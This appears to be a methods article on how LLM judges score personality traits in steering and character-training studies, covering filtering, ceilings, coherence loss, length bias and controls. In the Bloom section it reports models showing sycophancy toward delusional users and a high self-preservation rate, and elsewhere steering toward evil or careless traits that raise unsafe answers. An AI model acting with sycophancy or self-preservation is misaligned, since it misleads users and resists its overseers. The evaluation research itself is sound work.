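Fiedler found a more serious version of this error when two judges marked models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Applying the same sensitivity and specificity to both models put Gemma behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Separate samples and a weighted correction restored the right order, although Gemma's estimated lead of about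 14 points was too large.

The number of people who should rate each text depends on the correction. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated how chatbots supported users' control over their own decisions. One person's ratings agreed with the average of the others at only .32 (Krippendorff's alpha). When the correction is applied to a mean, such noise largely averages out, so it is usually better to collect one rating for each of 300 texts than three for each of 100, provided that many different people take part. When the correction uses sensitivity and specificity, a wrong human label counts as a judge's error and distorts the result, so it is better to have several people label each text and use the majority label.

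## Trait judges as the outcome measure in steering and character research

Researchers who try to change a model's character often use a trait judge to check whether they succeeded. They usually report a difference, such as the judge's scores with steering minus its scores without it, so some of the judge's errors cancel out, but others do not. In many studies, researchers also use the judge to help choose the data for the intervention.

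### The steering pipeline

Many recent steering studies adapt a procedure from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. Here is how it would work for the trait "outgoing":

| Step | What the researchers do | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Have a language model turn a description of the trait into five pairs of opposing instructions, 40 questions and a scoring rubric | Nothing |
| Elicit | Have the target model answer 20 of the questions under every instruction | Nothing |
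| Filter | Keep the answers that followed their instruction | Scores every answer, which decides what stays in |
| Extract | Calculate a direction from the model's activations | Nothing |
| Tune | Try several layers of the model and several strengths | Provides the scores for choosing between them |
| Test | Steer the model on the other 20 questions | Scores trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100 |

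The direction is a difference between two averages, and steering adds a multiple of it, α, to the model's activations:

direction = average activation in outgoing answers − average activation in reserved answers

steered activation = original activation + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The coherence score shows whether the text is still clear and makes sense.

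In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to filter answers by trait score. They kept answers to the trait-inducing instructions if they scored above 50, and answers to the opposing instructions if they scored below 50. They chose a judge from another company because Claude Haiku 3.5 had written the instructions. They then used the directions derived from the kept answers to forecast a chatbot's personality from its instructions, before it said anything. A mistake by the judge could therefore affect the forecasts, even though the judge never scored the forecasts themselves.

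Suppose 100 answers follow an instruction to be conscientious. Half plan ahead, and bullet points appear in half of the answers that plan ahead and half of those that don't. If the judge passes only answers with bullet points, 50 remain, and still only half of them plan ahead. A steering direction computed from these 50 captures more of the formatting than one computed from all 100, but no more of the planning. Steering with it produces answers with bullet points, and the same judge gives them high scores.

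The filter can also affect a study's main conclusion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for trait directions in 17 snapshots of OLMo 3 taken during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. They found usable directions after about 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier snapshots produced too few answers that the judge rated as both coherent and expressive of the trait. The researchers acknowledge that the directions may have existed earlier. With a stricter judge, the first usable directions could have been found later.

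In the tuning step, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini's scores to compare steering at five layers. Layer 20 gave an average trait score of 71, compared with 57 or less at the other four. Choosing the best of several settings by their scores on the test questions tends to exaggerate the result, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Ceilings and resistant traits

Feng and colleagues' method, PERSONA, covers both ends of each Big Five trait. The table shows the average scores GPT-4.1 mini gave Qwen2.5 7B at four steering strengths.

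| Trait | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
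| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Most scores rise steadily with the steering strength α. Dependability and calmness stay flat when α is positive because the unsteered model already scores above 93 on both, which leaves little room for an increase. Negative steering lowers both scores by at least 24 points, so the directions do affect these traits. Comparing pairs of answers directly might reveal an increase that the scale can't show.

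Self-interest barely responds, and the study's two other judges gave almost the same scores. Feng and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training. However, when they applied PERSONA to Llama 3 8B on another set of questions, GPT-4o scored low agreeableness, labelled "antagonistic" in that test, at 4.75 out of 5. The resistance may therefore be specific to the Qwen model, the questions or the wording of the trait.

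PERSONA also measured the effect of steering without trait scores, using the rate of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The Qwen model answered 25.3% of the requests unsafely without steering, 29.1% when steered to be more careless, and 21.1% when steered to be more nervous. These shifts are far smaller than the changes in trait scores, but steering evidently changed more than how the judge described the model's tone.

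### When the text stops making sense

An answer can score high on a trait and still be incoherent or off-topic. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including Big Five traits and impersonations of Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question in separate calls.

On personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and a simple instruction to the same model averaged 87.9. Across all behaviours, however, steering averaged much lower than instructions on coherence (49 against about 88) and relevance (44 against about 80). Using only the personality scores would therefore have made steering look like the better method. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, so the strength with the highest trait score may already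 have damaged the answers.

Standard ability tests may not detect the loss of coherence that steering can cause. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed by less than 0.5% for five of six traits, even at steering strengths where its coherence score had collapsed. Perplexity didn't track the collapse reliably either. Steering only three attention heads, small components that pass information between words, changed the traits with less loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues therefore compare methods by how much coherence remains at a given trait level, which is more informative than comparing the highest trait scores.

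### An audit of 53 traits with a local judge

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the pipeline to map 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b on their own hardware as the judge, so it also scored its own answers. They sorted the traits as follows:

- **Natural:** the trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points.
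- **Steerable:** it scores below 70 and gains at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** it scores below 70 and gains no more than 10 points, or the model won't produce usable contrasting answers.

| Group of traits | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
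| Primary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general group includes the Big Five. Its five intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b include "evil", because that model refused to write the evil examples.

A psychologist who had not seen the results called seven of the clinician traits desirable. Six of these were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits were. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models' defaults follow the norms of their training. This is plausible, but a judge that forms a favourable impression of any polite answer would also score it high on empathy, trustworthiness and humility. Researchers would need human ratings of the same answers to tell the two explanations apart.

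The labels also depend on the judge's severity. Suppose a trait scores 74 without steering and 78 with it, so it is labeled natural. A judge that is 10 points harsher would give it 64 and 68. The gain is still 4 points, but the trait would now be labeled intractable. Zeng and colleagues moved the 70-point cutoff by 5 points in each direction and no label changed. This suggests that small differences in severity don't affect the labels, but the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* differed by at least 15% of the scale.

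The researchers checked gpt-oss-20b as a judge by comparing it with GPT-4.1 mini on three traits, using answers from a third model, and the two judges' curves looked similar. As the researchers acknowledge, this check could not show whether gpt-oss-20b scores its own text differently, because neither judge had written the answers. The difference between the two models studied on general traits is therefore less certain than the results they share.

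Average scores can also mislead. The researchers raised gpt-oss-20b's average evil score to 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, by steering it with a direction taken from a less restricted version of the model. The largest possible standard deviation for that average on this scale is 48.6, so most answers must have scored either near 0, where steering failed, or near 100, where it overcame the model's restraint. The share of answers above a high score would describe this result better than the average does.

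### How role and style change the result

Nagao and colleagues' study, introduced in the first section, tested instructions instead of steering. It used 20 dialogues for each combination of personality, role and style in each language. The table shows how much of the variation in judged scores each factor accounted for in English, across all roles and styles. Combinations of factors and random variation account for the rest.

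| Trait | Personality instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

If a steering method happened to make a model's style more rational, a judge could give it much higher conscientiousness scores. Whether those scores are wrong depends on how readers see the same dialogues.

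The factors also interact. In casual chat, the emotional style lowered the conscientiousness score despite an instruction to be conscientious, but it did not do so when the model played a salesperson or customer. A researcher who tested only one role could draw the wrong conclusion about the others. Every casual-chat dialogue with the neuroticism instruction received the maximum neuroticism score, so the scores could not reflect any further effect of style.

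### Evaluations of character training

Character training changes a model's weights so that a personality persists without instructions. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving and poetic. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained the small models towards its answers and away from their own. The small models then generated more training data by writing reflections on their character and talking with themselves.

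To measure the change, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. GLM 4.5 Air then read the answer and judged which trait the model had chosen. The researchers calculated Elo ratings for about 150 traits from 25,000 such judgments. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from .44 before training to .87 after training on the loving character.

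This method avoids relying on a model's self-description, but it measures which of two traits a model picks, not how strongly the trait shows in ordinary answers. It is also circular, because GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the training examples and judged the outcome. If GLM 4.5 Air associates love with constant reassurance, the small models will learn to reassure and the judge will label the result as loving. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

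To test persistence, they trained a small classifier to recognise the 11 characters instead of using a language-model judge. They gave each model a conversation that began with an ordinary, out-of-character answer and asked it to say more. The classifier's F1 score was .86 to .95 for fully trained models and .66 to .84 for models trained without the self-generated data. This is good evidence that the trained manner persists, but it doesn't show that people would describe it as loving or sarcastic, because the classifier can use any feature that separates the characters, such as rhyme.

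Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 3 after each training stage and measured the change in the judge's score. Training on example answers weakened only the effect of steering towards impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell only after the next stage, in which the model learned from preferences between answers. Scores from a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, supported the steering results.

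### Bloom, a laboratory tool

Anthropic built Bloom to measure how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher describes. It works in four stages:

1. **Understanding:** a model analyses the description and any example conversations.
2. **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user, and any tools, in a conversation with the model under test.
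4. **Judgment:** a judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model call reviews the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy towards delusional users and self-preservation, with 100 conversations per behaviour and three repetitions. Claude Opus 4.1 ran all four stages, including judging. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, which raises the question of whether the judge favoured its own model family. It did not score all Claude models leniently, however, and gave Claude Opus 4.1 itself a self-preservation rate of 85%.

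To validate the judge, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, .86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at .75. GPT-5 reached .47 and GPT-OSS-120B only .23, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. With 40 conversations, the 95% interval around .86 runs from about .75 to .92. Because the labellers and the best judges both came from Anthropic, part of the agreement could reflect shared ideas of what counts as a trait such as sycophancy. Labels from people outside the company would test this.

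For nine of ten quirks, such as flattery, Bloom also distinguished ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to have the quirk. The exception was self-promotion, where a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The instructed quirks were strong and deliberate, so the test is weaker evidence that Bloom can detect subtle differences.

A cutoff of 7 makes the results easy to read but sensitive to severity. Suppose two models each have 100 conversations:

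| | Scores of 8 or more | Scores of 7 | Elicitation rate | Rate if the judge is one point harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 25 | 5 | 30% | 25% |

The order of the two models reverses under the harsher judge, even though it applies the same standard to both. In Anthropic's own case study of four models, changing Bloom's settings altered the rates but largely preserved the ranking. Reporting average scores alongside the rates would show when a ranking depends on the cutoff.

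### When a judge's bias cancels

A simple model shows which errors survive when a researcher subtracts one condition from another:

judge's score = human rating + severity + *b* × length + *s* × style + *d* × incoherence + random error

The human rating is the average that many readers would give. The coefficients *b*, *s* and *d* show how much more the judge reacts to each feature than readers do. Subtracting the unsteered average from the steered average gives:

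measured effect = real effect + *b* × change in length + *s* × change in style + *d* × change in incoherence

The judge's severity cancels out, as it does when a judge compares two texts. Each of the other biases cancels out only if the feature behind it didn't change or if the judge reacts to that feature as readers do. The model also requires scores to stay away from the ends of the scale. A judge that favors the middle of the scale would also make the real effect look smaller.

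Suppose steering has no effect on conscientiousness, and readers would give both sets of answers an average of 50 out of 100. The judge is 8 points too harsh and adds 5 points for every 100 words. Steering happens to make the answers longer:

| | Words | Human rating | Severity | Length bias | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 100 | 50 | −8 | +5 | 47 |
| Steered | 220 | 50 | −8 | +11 | 53 |

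The judge's scores rise by 6 points even though the trait has not increased. With 200 answers per condition and a standard deviation of 15, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 9, so the result is statistically significant. More answers would narrow the interval around 6 without correcting the error.

The size and direction of the error from a judge's length bias also depend on which answers serve as the baseline. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one model's aligned baseline answers on compassion averaged several hundred tokens, and its steered answers were far shorter. Stronger steering lengthened the answers only modestly or not at all. A judge that rewards length would therefore underrate the steered answers relative to the aligned baseline, but would distort comparisons between steering strengths much less.

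Judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions that were longer but no better. Three judges preferred the longer versions, with bias scores from .24 to .44, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, at −.12. A correlation between ratings and length is also not necessarily an error. In the data from Contreras, responsiveness ratings of single replies correlated with word count at .23 for people and .13 for judges, so the judges showed no sign of relying on length more than people did.

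Biases of this size matter most for small effects. A 6-point error could account for all of a reported 5-point gain, but not for the rise in carelessness from 3 to 96 in PERSONA.

### Checks that make a result credible

The final judge should come from a different model family than the one that filtered the data, and should use a separately written rubric. Otherwise, both may apply the same mistaken definition of the trait, and a steering direction built on that mistake can score highly. Researchers should also choose the steering layer and strength on one set of questions and report results on another.

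Steering with a random direction of the same size is a useful control. If it raises the trait score by 5 points, a gain of 8 from the real direction is weak evidence of a trait-specific effect. Researchers can also extract a control direction after shuffling the labels on the contrasting answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both controls, while Zeng and colleagues list the lack of both among the limitations of the audit.

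Researchers should report coherence and relevance scores next to the trait score at every steering strength. Deleting incoherent answers can create a false effect. Suppose the trait score averages 40 on 60 questions that bring out the trait and 15 on another 40 that don't, for an overall average of 30. If steering makes the answers to those 40 questions incoherent and changes nothing else, deleting them raises the steered average to 40. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same remaining questions and reporting how many answers steering made incoherent.

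The simplest check for length is to report word counts for each condition. Researchers can also pad some unsteered answers with repeated sentences, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does to test judges of answer quality, and see whether the trait score rises. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compares judges' correlations with human ratings before and after controlling for length. Controlling for length in the measured effect needs more care, because talkativeness is part of extraversion and the adjustment could remove some of the change the researcher wants to measure.

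Scoring the other four Big Five traits, in more than one role, shows whether the intervention changed only its target. If a direction intended for conscientiousness also lowers extraversion and makes every answer sound formal, the researcher may have found a direction for rational style instead.

Human ratings are the most direct check, provided that raters see ordinary answers from both conditions without knowing which is which. The previous section's correction then needs a separate sample for each condition. In the length example, the judge scores unsteered answers 3 points too low and steered answers 3 points too high, so the corrected effect is zero. With another 100 human-rated answers per condition, and a standard deviation of 12 for the differences between human and judge scores, the margin of error is about 4.4 points. That is small enough to confirm most of the large changes in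 PERSONA, but confirming a gain of 2 or 3 points would take several times as many ratings.
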